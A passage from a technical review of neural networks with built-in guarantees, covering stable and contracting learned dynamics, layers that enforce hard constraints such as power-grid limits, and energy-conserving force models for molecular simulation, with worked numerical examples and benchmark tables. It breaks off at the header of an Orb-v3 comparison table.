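Manek and Kolter tested the method on simulated chains of pendulums. With eight links, the errors of their stable model and an unconstrained network both grew at first, but the stable model's error later fell while the unconstrained network's kept rising. Some of that fall is automatic, since the real chain and the stable model both end at rest in the same position. The result shows that the model avoids runaway errors, but it is weaker evidence that the model accurately predicts the motion before the chain comes to rest.

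### From continuous motion to time steps

The theorem assumes continuous motion, but a computer simulates it in steps. A velocity of −30x makes V = x²/2 fall very fast, so the model does not correct it. However, a simple simulation with a time step of 0.1 moves the state from x to x − 3x = −2x, so the distance from zero doubles at every step. A smaller step would work here, but no single step size works for every parameter setting, because the trial velocity can be arbitrarily steep.

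*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) guarantees stability by correcting the model's individual steps. A network computes a trial next state x′. If the Lyapunov function V is more than β times its current value there, for a fixed β below 1, the model multiplies x′ by βV(x)/V(x′). This brings V within the limit whenever V is convex. For example, if V = x²/2, β = ½ and x = 2, the next V may be at most 1. A trial state of 3 has V = 4.5, so the model scales it by 1/4.5 to 0.67, where V is only 0.22. This correction is much larger than necessary, since any state up to 1.41 would have been allowed. A second version meets the limit exactly and does not need a convex V, but it has to solve an equation numerically at every corrected step.

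Lawrence and colleagues also model random systems by making the average prediction stable and shrinking the noise as that average nears the equilibrium. This suits only systems whose noise dies away as they settle.

### Contraction

If a motor drives the pendulum, the state may never settle. Contraction is a kind of stability that needs no equilibrium. A model contracts if any two copies of it that receive the same inputs converge on each other, wherever they start. For starting states a and b,

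‖xₜᵃ − xₜᵇ‖ ≤ K rᵗ ‖a − b‖

where K is a positive constant and r is at least 0 and less than 1. The model xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ contracts. Two copies that start 8 apart are 1 apart after three steps, whatever the inputs u are.

Staying bounded is a much weaker property. Manchester and colleagues give the example of a double pendulum, whose motion stays bounded because its energy never rises. After a large initial swing, however, the pendulum is chaotic, and two almost identical starts soon lead to very different motions.

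Searching only among contracting models is difficult, even for linear models, because the average of two stable models can be unstable. The linear model xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix A has a magnitude below 1. Manchester and colleagues give the example of two matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). The largest eigenvalue of each is 0.5, so both models are stable. Their average has rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.25. A training algorithm that moved in a straight line from one of these stable models to the other would therefore pass through unstable models.

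The remedy is to write the model as Exₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ, so that A = E⁻¹F. The extra matrix E adds no new behaviour, but it allows a stability condition that survives averaging. It also leads to a formula that gives only stable models. With one state variable, the formula takes two freely trainable vectors p and q and sets

A = 2p·q / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖² + 2ε)

The magnitude of 2p·q is at most ‖p‖² + ‖q‖², because neither ‖p − q‖² nor ‖p + q‖² can be negative. A therefore stays strictly between −1 and 1 for every p and q. For example, A is 8/9 when p = (2, 0), q = (2, 1) and ε is negligible.

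### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extend this idea to neural networks. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a state x, an input u, an output y and a set of neurons w:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + bₓ
yₜ = C₂xₜ + D₂₁wₜ + D₂₂uₜ + b_y
wₜ = σ(D₁₁wₜ + C₁xₜ + D₁₂uₜ + b_v)

The neurons appear on both sides of the third equation, so the program has to solve it for their values. The "equilibrium" in the name refers to this solution, not to a resting state of the system. In the simpler acyclic version, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the program computes them in order.

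The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, as it does for most common activation functions. If two copies of the network differ in what enters a neuron, its outputs therefore differ in the same direction and by no more. Revay and colleagues use this fact to prove that a REN contracts if the following matrix is positive definite, which means that vᵀMv is positive for every non-zero vector v:

M =
( E + Eᵀ − P, −C̃ᵀ, Fᵀ )
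( −C̃, 2Λ − D̃ − D̃ᵀ, B̃ᵀ )
( F, B̃, P )

Here F = EA, B̃ = EB₁, C̃ = ΛC₁ and D̃ = ΛD₁₁. The diagonal matrix Λ gives each neuron a positive weight, and E and P together define the distance between two copies. When M is positive definite, that distance falls at every step.

Earlier methods had to enforce such a condition during training, which limited them to fairly small networks. Revay and colleagues instead start from a matrix X of freely trainable numbers and set

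M = XᵀX + εI

where I is the identity matrix. This M is positive definite for any X, because vᵀMv equals ‖Xv‖² + ε‖v‖². The program then reads E, F, P and the other matrices off the blocks of M. This is a direct parameterisation: every setting of the free numbers gives a contracting model, so ordinary gradient descent can search without constraints.

A similar construction also enforces a chosen Lipschitz bound on the map from the whole input sequence to the whole output sequence. Revay and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet shaken by a device on its wing. All the models had about 118,000 parameters. The table gives the results for acyclic RENs, with the error as a percentage of the size of the true output.

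| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Highest sensitivity found by search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None chosen (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Requiring contraction alone did not visibly reduce accuracy here. The REN was slightly more accurate than an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, and much more accurate than an earlier contracting network, which had an error of 24%. Adding a sensitivity bound of 10 nearly doubled the error. The tighter bounds of 10, 20 and 40 are informative because they are within 15% of the sensitivities actually found, whereas the transformer that matched its baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. These were small models of a structure whose vibrations do die away, so the assumption of contraction was correct for this task.

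### A REN in a flight controller

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) adds a REN to a conventional controller for a four-rotor drone. The conventional controller calculates the thrust needed to return the drone to its planned path. A physical model predicts the drone's next state. The REN takes the prediction error and the upcoming part of the path as inputs, and outputs an extra acceleration command.

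If the physical model is exact, the difference contains only outside disturbances such as gusts. The REN's commands then don't affect its own input, so it adds no feedback loop that could become unstable. The REN is contracting, and the drone with its conventional controller is assumed to be contracting too. When one contracting system feeds another, the combined system is also contracting.

Pries and Ryll trained the REN in simulation on 100,000 looping paths with random forces. They compared it with the conventional controller alone and with model predictive control, which plans ahead by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. The table shows the typical distance from the planned path in metres. The figures in brackets are the share of 30 flights that crashed, where reported.

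| Simulated test | Conventional | Predictive | Conventional + REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal loop beyond the motors' limits | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| Vertical loop beyond the limits | 5.47 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Figure of eight beyond the limits | 2.04 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Drone 30% heavier than modelled | 0.89 (7%) | 0.78 (10%) | 0.62 (0%) |
| Outside force of 15 newtons | 0.65 (7%) | 0.71 (27%) | 0.34 (3%) |

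The REN greatly improved the conventional controller on three paths that no drone with those motors could follow exactly, though predictive control was still better on two of them. The REN handled disturbances best, and it took 0.58 milliseconds to compute each command, compared with about 3 for predictive control. In one real flight through strong wind, it stayed closer to the path than the other two controllers.

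One of the 30 flights under the 15-newton force still crashed. That force is about twice the drone's weight, and the proof assumes that the conventional controller can stabilise the drone, which is not always possible with real motors. The basic proof also does not cover the test with a heavier drone. When the physical model is wrong, the REN's commands affect its own input, and Pries and Ryll note that this loop could become unstable unless the REN's Lipschitz constant is small enough. The lack of crashes in that test is therefore only experimental evidence of robustness.

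### Systems with several resting states or cycles

Under a constant input, a contracting model settles into a single resting state. It cannot represent a light switch, which has two resting positions, or a heartbeat, which keeps cycling. Manek and Kolter's model has the same limitation, so it does not quite fit even the pendulum. A perfectly balanced upright pendulum is also at equilibrium, though an unstable one, but the model has to give it a non-zero velocity there. If the angle is stored as an ordinary number, a pendulum that goes over the top comes to rest at 360°, but the model predicts that it unwinds a full turn to get back to 0°.

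Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, replace the single equilibrium with an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it has entered. It can be a closed loop, as in a steady oscillation, or a line of resting states. The designer rarely knows the shape of the loop in advance, so the model learns it in five steps:

1. An invertible network maps the state to new coordinates, in which the loop is a plain circle.
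2. An unrestricted network computes a trial velocity in those coordinates.
3. A Lyapunov correction pushes the state towards the circle, using a V that is zero everywhere on it.
4. On the circle itself, a second correction removes any velocity that would leave it.
5. The model converts the corrected velocity back to the original coordinates.

The state can still move around the circle at whatever speed the model learns.

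Takeishi and Kawahara tested this on a simulated flow past a cylinder, which develops a repeating pattern of vortices. They compressed 89,351 measurements of the flow into 26 numbers and trained the models only on data from before the pattern had fully formed. They then started each model from a nearly complete pattern. An unconstrained model and a single-equilibrium model both failed to reproduce the cycle, while the new model produced a plausible one, slightly out of step with the true flow. However, the designer had to know beforehand that a cycle existed. The same architecture could keep predicting vortices forever if it were applied to a flow that eventually becomes still.

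### When does the proof cover the real system?

All of these guarantees apply to the learned model. According to Bae and colleagues, the Lyapunov correction certifies a surrogate system close to the real one. To prove anything about the real system, an engineer also needs a bound on the difference between the two.

If the real velocity differs from the learned one by at most δ, V changes in the real system at a rate of at most −αV + δ‖∇V‖. With V = x²/2, this bound is negative only when |x| is greater than 2δ/α. If α is 1 and δ is 0.1, the proof guarantees only that the real system gets to within 0.2 of the equilibrium. To prove that it converges all the way, the engineer would need the modelling error to shrink near the equilibrium, staying at or below c|x| for some constant c less than α/2.

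Revay and colleagues derive a similar limit for an observer, a program that estimates a system's hidden state from measurements. They trained a contracting REN to estimate 51 values along a simulated chemical reaction from a single reading at its centre and a known input at its ends. Because the observer contracts, the effect of a wrong initial guess fades, but the observer still makes an error at each step. If each of these errors is at most ρ, the estimate's total error ends up no larger than 2ρ/(1 − r) times a factor that depends on how the model measures distance. With ρ = 0.01, r = 0.9 and a factor of 1, this limit is 0.2.

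Both limits require the worst error over every state the system might visit, which a low average error on test data does not bound. One way to bound it is to measure the real system on a fine grid. If every state lies within a distance h of a measured one, the error anywhere is at most the largest measured error plus (L + L′)h, where L and L′ are the Lipschitz constants of the real and learned velocities. The engineer can bound L′ from the network, but has to assume a value for L or derive it from physics. The grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. A single pendulum has two variables, so a grid with ten values of each takes 100 measurements. The eight-link chain has sixteen, so it would take 10¹⁶.

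## How can a network be prevented from breaking a known constraint?

Grid operators repeatedly decide how much power each plant should produce. The plan should be cheap, but it must meet demand, obey the physics of the grid and keep every plant within its limits. Conventional optimisation programs, called solvers, can find such plans but are slow on large grids, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict a plan directly from the demand. Even a small constraint violation can make a plan useless, because supply has to match demand. Similarly, learned components of climate models should produce outputs that conserve energy.

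In *DC3*, Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) trained one network with a penalty for breaking the constraints, using a standard test grid with 57 nodes. Its plans cost 3.69 on average, while the solver's best plans cost 3.81. The network's plans were cheaper only because they did not satisfy the power-flow equations. The worst error in a typical plan was 0.19.

### Why penalties leave violations

Suppose a plant can produce at most 1 unit, but the cost alone would be lowest at 2. With a penalty of weight λ, training minimises

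(y − 2)² + λ max(0, y − 1)²

The minimum is at y = 1 + 1/(1 + λ), which is above the limit for every λ. Raising λ shrinks the violation, from 0.1 at λ = 9 to 0.01 at λ = 99, but the penalty then dominates the objective. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) shows this trade-off on a small control problem, where a small weight did not enforce the constraints and a large one enforced them but worsened the objective.

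As with the rising curves earlier, a penalty does not guarantee that a network satisfies a constraint at points where training never applied it. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) fitted networks to 50 points of a function whose outputs had to avoid certain regions. The training inputs lay between −1.2 and 1.2, and the test inputs between −2 and 2. The penalty did not reduce the largest violation, which averaged 3.70 with the penalty and 3.16 without it.

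### One linear constraint

A projection layer lets the network compute any raw output ŷ and then moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Suppose two plants share a power line that can carry 1 unit, so that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. This constraint has the general form aᵀy ≤ b, with a = (1, 1) and b = 1.

If ŷ is already feasible, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest feasible point lies straight across the boundary, in the direction of −a, because any sideways movement would add distance without reducing aᵀy. The answer therefore has the form ŷ − ta, and t must be just large enough for the constraint to hold:

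aᵀ(ŷ − ta) = b, so t = (aᵀŷ − b)/‖a‖²

One formula covers both cases:

P(ŷ) = ŷ − a · max(0, aᵀŷ − b)/‖a‖²

The raw output (0.9, 0.5) adds up to 1.4, which is 0.4 too much. Since ‖a‖² = 2, the layer subtracts 0.2 from each number and returns (0.7, 0.3).

The result satisfies the constraint exactly, apart from rounding, and both a and b can depend on the input. For example, if the line can carry less in hot weather, b can decrease as the temperature rises. Bae and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov correction described earlier is the same projection, with a = ∇V and b = −αV.

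### Several linear constraints

Correcting an output to satisfy one constraint can make it violate another. If the first plant must also produce at least 0.75, the answer (0.7, 0.3) is no longer acceptable. Finding the nearest point that satisfies several constraints generally requires solving a small optimisation problem for every input, at every training step.

Min and Azizan's method, HardNet, avoids this by giving up on the nearest point. Stack the constraints as the rows of a matrix A, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u, so that l ≤ Ay ≤ u. The layer computes

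P(ŷ) = ŷ + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ [max(0, l − Aŷ) − max(0, Aŷ − u)]

The bracket lists how far each row is outside its bounds. The matrix in front of it turns that list into a change in y that moves each violated row exactly to its bound and leaves the value of every other row unchanged. In the example, the total of 1.4 is too high, but the first plant's 0.9 is acceptable, so HardNet keeps the 0.9 and subtracts the excess 0.4 from the second plant, which gives (0.9, 0.1). The nearest feasible point, (0.75, 0.25), is 0.29 away from the raw output, compared with 0.4 for HardNet's answer, but both satisfy the constraints exactly.

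The formula works only if AAᵀ has an inverse. A must therefore have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so it can have at most as many rows as there are outputs. This condition is easy to break. For example, if neither plant can produce a negative amount, the constraints are y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. A then has three rows for two outputs, so HardNet cannot enforce all three constraints.

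### Repeated corrections

DC3, the 2021 method of Donti and colleagues, handles equations and inequalities separately. In its "completion" step, the network predicts only some of the variables and the program solves the equations for the rest. If two plants must supply exactly 1 unit and the network predicts y₁ = 0.8, the program sets y₂ to 0.2. The "correction" step then reduces any remaining violations by gradient descent, adjusting y₂ along with y₁ so that the equations still hold. Suppose y₁ may not exceed 0.6. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the violation, so y₁ goes from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.65. After ten steps, the violation is about 0.0002.

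Completion solves linear equations exactly, but DC3 solves the power-flow equations with Newton's method, which is accurate only to a tolerance. Correction reaches the limits only after infinitely many steps, and Donti and colleagues guarantee convergence only for linear constraints. On the 57-node grid, DC3's plans cost 3.82 on average, and the reported violations rounded to 0.00. In three of the 100 test cases, however, slight constraint violations made the plan cheaper than the optimum, by as much as 5.5%.

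Grontas and colleagues' method, Πnet, looks for the nearest feasible point itself. The feasible set must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. Linear constraints always give a convex set, and so do some curved ones, such as a limit on a vector's length.

With the three constraints that HardNet could not handle, correcting the total of the raw output (1.5, 0.2) gives (1.15, −0.15). Raising the negative number to zero then gives (1.15, 0), whose total is again too high. Repeating the two corrections gives (1.075, 0), then (1.0375, 0), and so on towards (1, 0). The excess halves each time but never reaches zero.

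Πnet also alternates between two sets that are each easy to project onto. It introduces an extra variable for each inequality, such as v = y₁ + y₂. The first set contains all the points that satisfy the equations, including these definitions. The second contains all the points whose variables lie within their bounds. Simple alternation finds a point in both sets, but not necessarily the nearest one, so Πnet uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which keeps a running point s and repeats three steps:

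1. Find z, the nearest point to s that satisfies the equations.
2. Compute 2z − s, average its y-part with the raw output, and clip the result to the bounds. Call this t.
3. Add ω(t − z) to s, where ω is a fixed number between 0 and 2.

Once t and z are equal, they lie in both sets. Grontas and colleagues prove that the process converges to the nearest feasible point if some point satisfies the constraints strictly. In practice, it stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns z, so the equations hold exactly but the inequalities hold only to a tolerance.

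Training also needs the gradient of the layer. Tracing it back through every round would take a lot of memory. Instead, Πnet uses the fact that another round would no longer change s once the process has converged. If Φ is the effect of one round, then s = Φ(s, ŷ), and small changes in ŷ and s satisfy

(I − ∂Φ/∂s) ds = (∂Φ/∂ŷ) dŷ

Solving this one linear system gives the gradient, however many rounds the layer took.

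Grontas and colleagues also used Πnet to plan the movements of groups of vehicles, in problems with up to about 9,000 variables and constraints. They left out collision avoidance because the space around an obstacle is not convex.

### Nonlinear constraints

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace curved constraints with straight-line approximations and correct the output repeatedly. If r(y) lists the violations at y, and J contains the slopes of the constraints there, each step is

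yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(yₖ)

With ε = 0, this is HardNet's correction for the approximated constraints. HardNet holds every satisfied constraint at its current value, which can stop the output from ever reaching the feasible set when the boundaries curve. A positive ε loosens that restriction and guarantees that the inverse exists for any number of constraints.

Suppose the output must lie in the circle y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1 and the raw output is (2, 0). The violation is 3 and the slope is 4. Without damping, the first step moves y₁ to 1.25 and the second moves it to 1.025. With damping of ε = 12, the first step only moves y₁ to 1.57. In both cases the output approaches the circle from outside, so the constraint holds only to a tolerance.

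The convergence theorem concerns V = ½‖r‖², half the sum of the squared violations, and makes three assumptions:

- The gradient of V has a Lipschitz constant L.
- The constraint functions have a Lipschitz constant G.
- V has no flat points except at its minimum V*. More precisely, ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V − V*) for some positive μ.

If ε is greater than L/2, V − V* shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. In the circle example, L is 22, so ε must exceed 11. For ε = 12, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only 5.6% per step, although the first step reduces V by 76%.

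The third assumption can fail in ordinary problems. Suppose a vehicle must instead stay outside the circle, and the network's raw output is exactly at the circle's centre. The slope there is zero, so the correction is also zero and the output stays inside the obstacle. Goertzen and colleagues give a sufficient condition that rules this out, but the designer would have to show that it holds for every output the network might produce.

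Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, turn each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 into an equation, g(y) + s² = 0. The slack, s², is the room left before the limit. If a speed limit is 10 and the speed is 7, then s² = 3. Their network predicts the slack together with the output, which gives the iterative projection a better starting point. The projection converges only locally, so the raw output must already be close to feasible. They therefore train the network with penalties before switching on the projection. They tested DiffSlack on vehicle paths with 200 nonlinear constraints on collisions, curvature and spacing, and report a higher success rate than DC3. They also drove a real vehicle along the planned paths.

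### Does a projection limit what the network can learn?

Some ways of enforcing a constraint make a model useless. For example, a network that always outputs 0 satisfies the constraint that its output be below 1. A sufficiently large ordinary network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation. Min and Azizan prove that a network with their HardNet layer can still do this for every continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

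The proof is simplest for a nearest-point projection onto a convex set. If the true answer is feasible and the raw output is within 0.01 of it, the projected output is also within 0.01, because projection cannot increase the distance to any feasible point. HardNet can increase the distance, but by no more than a fixed factor, which is at most 6.2 for the two-row matrix above. A raw error of 0.01 therefore becomes at most 0.062. A more accurate raw network can make the corrected error as small as desired.

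If the constraints are true, these layers add no approximation error. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training still has to find them.

### Vanishing gradients

Projection can make training harder. For example, under the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, the raw outputs (0.9, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6) both become (0.7, 0.3). Moving the raw output directly towards or away from the boundary doesn't change the projected output, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

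Suppose the correct answer is (0.3, 0.3), which is well inside the limit, and the raw output starts at (0.9, 0.5). Training can move the raw output only parallel to the boundary. It ends at (0.7, 0.7), which the layer corrects to (0.5, 0.5), the point on the boundary closest to the correct answer. The gradient is now zero, so this example can no longer move the output, though other training examples share the same parameters and may still move it. At a corner where several constraints meet, the gradient parallel to the boundary can also be zero.

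Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this by never sending two raw outputs to the same point. The designer chooses an anchor u₀ strictly inside a convex feasible set. For a raw output u, let q(u) be u itself if it is feasible, and otherwise the point where the straight line from u₀ to u leaves the set. The layer returns

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²)(q(u) − u₀)

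where r is a positive function that rises towards 1 but never reaches it. One possible choice is r(ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ). With the anchor at (0, 0), the raw output (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.43, 0.24). Doubling it to (1.8, 1.0) gives (0.54, 0.30), whereas stopping at the boundary would give (0.64, 0.36) in both cases. Schneider and Kuhn prove that the map is one-to-one and that, wherever its slope exists, no direction has a zero slope. At those points, the gradient can vanish only if the loss is flat at the corrected output itself.

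However, the layer cannot reach the boundary, where the best answer to an optimisation problem often lies. The cheapest plant, for example, should usually run at full capacity. Schneider and Kuhn show that if raw outputs can be at most M from the anchor, the best attainable loss exceeds the true optimum by at most L(1 − r(M²)) times the distance from the anchor to the best answer, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and M is large enough to reach that answer. With the r above and M = 10, the factor 1 − r(M²) is about 0.01. The gradient also shrinks gradually far from the anchor, though it never reaches zero. At a distance of 10, moving the raw output outwards by 1 moves the answer by only about 0.2% of the distance to the boundary. In their tests, the method did particularly well at choosing investment portfolios and ran much faster than layers that solve an optimisation problem.

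### Accuracy and speed

Min and Azizan compared the methods on optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The constraints were linear, but the objective was not convex. The times in the table are for the whole test set.

| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Largest violation of an equation | Test time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms | None |
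| Network without constraints | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 78 s |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms | 1,344 s |

HardNet came within 1.3% of the solver's objective, and DC3 within 12%. The penalty network broke all 50 equations. HardNet took about 17 times as much training as the penalty network. The problem had 100 constraints on 100 outputs, the most that HardNet's rank condition allows.

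Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on problems of the same kind and on ones ten times larger. They counted a problem as solved if the answer was within 5% of the optimum and violated no constraint by more than 0.001. Πnet solved the vast majority of the non-convex test problems at both sizes. On the larger ones, DC3 diverged during training with its default settings, and after retuning, its answers still violated the constraints by too much to be useful. The next table compares typical running times.

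| Problem | Conventional solver | Πnet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variables, convex | 0.6 to 1.9 ms | 5.5 ms |
| 1,000 variables, convex | 60 to 666 ms | 6.3 ms |
| 100 variables, non-convex | 33 ms | 5.6 ms |
| 1,000 variables, non-convex | 10.2 s | 6.3 ms |
| 1,024 non-convex problems with 1,000 variables each | 10,720 s | 0.28 s |

The lower figures for the convex problems are for a solver that reuses calculations from one problem to the next. For a single small convex problem, the solver is faster and more accurate than the network, so there is no reason to train a network. The reason to use Πnet is its speed on large or non-convex problems, especially in batches, where it reduces almost three hours of computing to less than a second.

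HardNet can also keep a controller safe. Min and Azizan trained one to steer a simulated wheeled robot around two obstacles. A barrier function h is positive wherever the robot is safe. If h must change at a rate of at least −αh, it can fall only slowly as it approaches zero. When the robot's dynamics are known and have a suitable form, this requirement is a linear inequality on the robot's commands.

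HardNet never violated the constraints, and its average cost was 519. The penalty network's was 480, so the guarantee raised the cost by about 8%. The penalty network's paths appeared to miss the obstacles, but they violated the constraints, which included a safety margin. A conventional safe controller, which makes the smallest possible change to a controller designed without obstacles, had an average cost of 948.

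### Impossible and mistaken constraints

All these methods assume that a feasible answer exists. Suppose a plant must supply at least 0.8 units over a line that can carry only 0.5. For a raw output of 0.6, HardNet's formula adds 0.2 to meet the lower bound and subtracts 0.1 to meet the upper one. The result, 0.7, breaks both bounds, and HardNet gives no error message. Πnet would stop after its usual number of rounds and return a point that satisfies the equations but not all the inequalities. For HardNet++, the theorem guarantees only that V approaches its minimum, which in this case is above zero. A program can catch these failures with little computation by rechecking the constraints after the layer has run.

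That check cannot detect a constraint that is feasible but wrong. If the shared power line can really carry 1.5 units but the designer enters 1, the layer changes a perfect raw output of (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3). The approximation error is then 0.28, but the measured violation is zero. The universal-approximation theorem doesn't apply, because the true function violates the stated constraint. The designer can look for such mistakes before training by checking whether known good answers satisfy the constraints.

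A correct constraint can improve accuracy. In Min and Azizan's test with the forbidden regions, HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the unconstrained network, because the constraints carried information about inputs that the training data did not cover.

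## Do built-in physical laws keep long simulations stable?

A constraint layer corrects one output at a time, but a long simulation may use millions of outputs, each of which affects the next input. A network can therefore satisfy its constraints and make only small errors at every step, yet still ruin the simulation. Chemists and climate scientists have tried to prevent this by building physical laws into their networks.

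### Why small errors can ruin a rollout

Suppose a climate model advances in steps of 20 minutes, or 26,280 steps a year, and a learned component gets the temperature wrong by 0.001 degrees at each step. If the errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.16 degrees after a year. If they always have the same sign, they add up to 26 degrees, even though a test of single steps would give both cases the same score.

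Averages also hide rare failures. If the model divides the atmosphere into 384 columns of air and the network makes one prediction per column at each step, the network makes about 10 million predictions per simulated year. A bad error with a one-in-a-million chance per prediction would occur about ten times a year, and a single one might crash the simulation. Small errors can also push the simulation into states absent from the training data, where the network's errors may be much larger.

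### Predicting forces or energy

A molecular simulation computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so chemists train networks on their results. Some networks output the forces directly. Others output a single number, the potential energy V of the whole arrangement of atoms, and the program computes the forces as its negative gradient:

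f = −∇V

Forces of this kind are conservative, meaning they conserve energy. When the atoms move with velocity v, their kinetic energy changes at the rate f·v and their potential energy at the rate ∇V·v. The total energy changes at the sum of these rates, f·v + ∇V·v, which is zero when f = −∇V. This holds for any parameters, so energy conservation is guaranteed by construction. The Lyapunov guarantee described earlier instead required V to fall.

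A closed loop shows what can go wrong with direct predictions. Imagine a particle on a spring that pulls it towards the origin with the force (−x, −y), and a direct model that predicts

(−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x)

The error is only 1% of the true force at every point. When the particle travels anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1, the true force always points to the centre, at right angles to the motion, so it does no work. The error always points along the motion, so it adds 0.01 × 2π, or about 0.063 units of energy, on each lap. In these units, a freely orbiting particle starts with a total energy of 1, so it gains about 6% per lap. After 100 laps it has more than 500 times its original energy.

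If a model instead predicts the energy V and derives the forces from it, those forces do no net work around any closed loop, because V has the same value at the end as at the start. If the predicted energy were 1% too large everywhere, the forces would also be 1% too large everywhere. The particle would orbit about 0.5% too fast indefinitely, but it would not gain energy.

### Heating in simulated water

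Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured how far the forces from several direct models are from conservative. They used the Jacobian, the table of how much each force component changes with each atomic coordinate. If the forces are derived from an energy V, this table is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. Their measure λ is the size of the table's antisymmetric part divided by the size of the whole table. It is 0 for conservative forces, at most 1, and about 0.01 for the spring example.

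On a few arrangements of water molecules, the asymmetry measure λ was 0.004 for a direct version of PET, which the team trained specifically on water. It was 0.015 for Orb-v2 and 0.017 for Equiformer, two general-purpose models, and 0.032 for an older design. The asymmetry fades more slowly with distance than the forces between atoms do, so despite these small values, it was almost as large as the interaction itself for distant pairs. The largest relative errors therefore affect the slow, collective movements that chemists often want to study.

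The team then simulated isolated water that started at 300 kelvin (27°C). With the conservative PET model, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With the direct version, it rose by about 0.007 degrees per femtosecond (7,000 billion degrees per second). This is hardly noticeable in one step, but the water would reach its boiling point in about ten picoseconds (10,000 femtoseconds). Orb-v2 heated the water about ten times faster, although it had not been trained on this dataset. The problem was hard to see from the usual accuracy test, since the direct PET model's average force error was only about 30% larger than the conservative model's.

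Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to keep the temperature constant. It can remove the excess heat, but using it has a drawback. The table shows how far the average temperature was from 300 kelvin with direct forces. The times indicate how quickly the thermostat acts.

| Thermostat | PET, direct | Orb-v2, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Each atom separately, 1,000 femtoseconds | +12.8 | +51.0 |
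| Each atom separately, 100 femtoseconds | +1.4 | +4.2 |
| Each atom separately, 10 femtoseconds | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| All atoms together, 10 femtoseconds | +0.3 | +1.0 |

Adjusting each atom separately disturbs its natural motion. At 10 femtoseconds, the thermostat slowed the molecules' diffusion by a factor of about five, so a simulation must run much longer to explore the same range of arrangements. The extra running time cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

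Adjusting all the atoms together barely disturbs their motion but can only correct their average temperature. With Orb-v2, the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, although both should have had the same temperature. Bigi and colleagues also tried adjusting the velocities to keep the total energy constant. This reduced the runaway heating, but large distortions remained.

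### The cost of gradients, and two hybrids

To compute the gradient of the energy, a program has to work back through the network after each prediction. According to Bigi and colleagues, this typically makes a simulation two to three times slower and training about three times slower.

Soft constraints are impractical here. Data augmentation can teach a network a symmetry, but no transformation of the training examples teaches it to conserve energy. A penalty on λ would work in principle, but computing the whole Jacobian takes up to three evaluations per atom, or up to 3,000 for 1,000 atoms.

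The team instead recommends networks that can produce both kinds of force. Their first use is in training. The network learns direct forces first, which is fast, and the team then fine-tunes its energy output so that the gradient also gives accurate forces. This matched a conservative model's accuracy in much less training time.

The second is in simulation, where the program moves the atoms with the direct forces and, every eighth step, also computes the conservative forces and corrects the motion for the difference. If conservative forces take twice as long to compute as direct ones, the average step should in theory take 1 + (2 − 1)/8, or 1.125, times as long as in a purely direct simulation. In practice the simulation was about 20% slower, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative one. This looks like the best compromise for most simulations, since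 it loses little speed and still corrects the cause of the heating.

### Conservative forces also need to be continuous

Bigi and colleagues expected the problem to become less severe as datasets and models improved. In *Orb-v3*, Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) trained the successor to Orb-v2 on about 55 million atomic structures and released it in four versions. The versions differ in whether they compute forces as gradients and whether each atom interacts with all atoms within range or only with its 20 nearest neighbours. The limit saves time but makes the forces discontinuous.

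| Version | Conservative? | Continuous? | Total energy | Steps per second (1,000 atoms) | Thermal conductivity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
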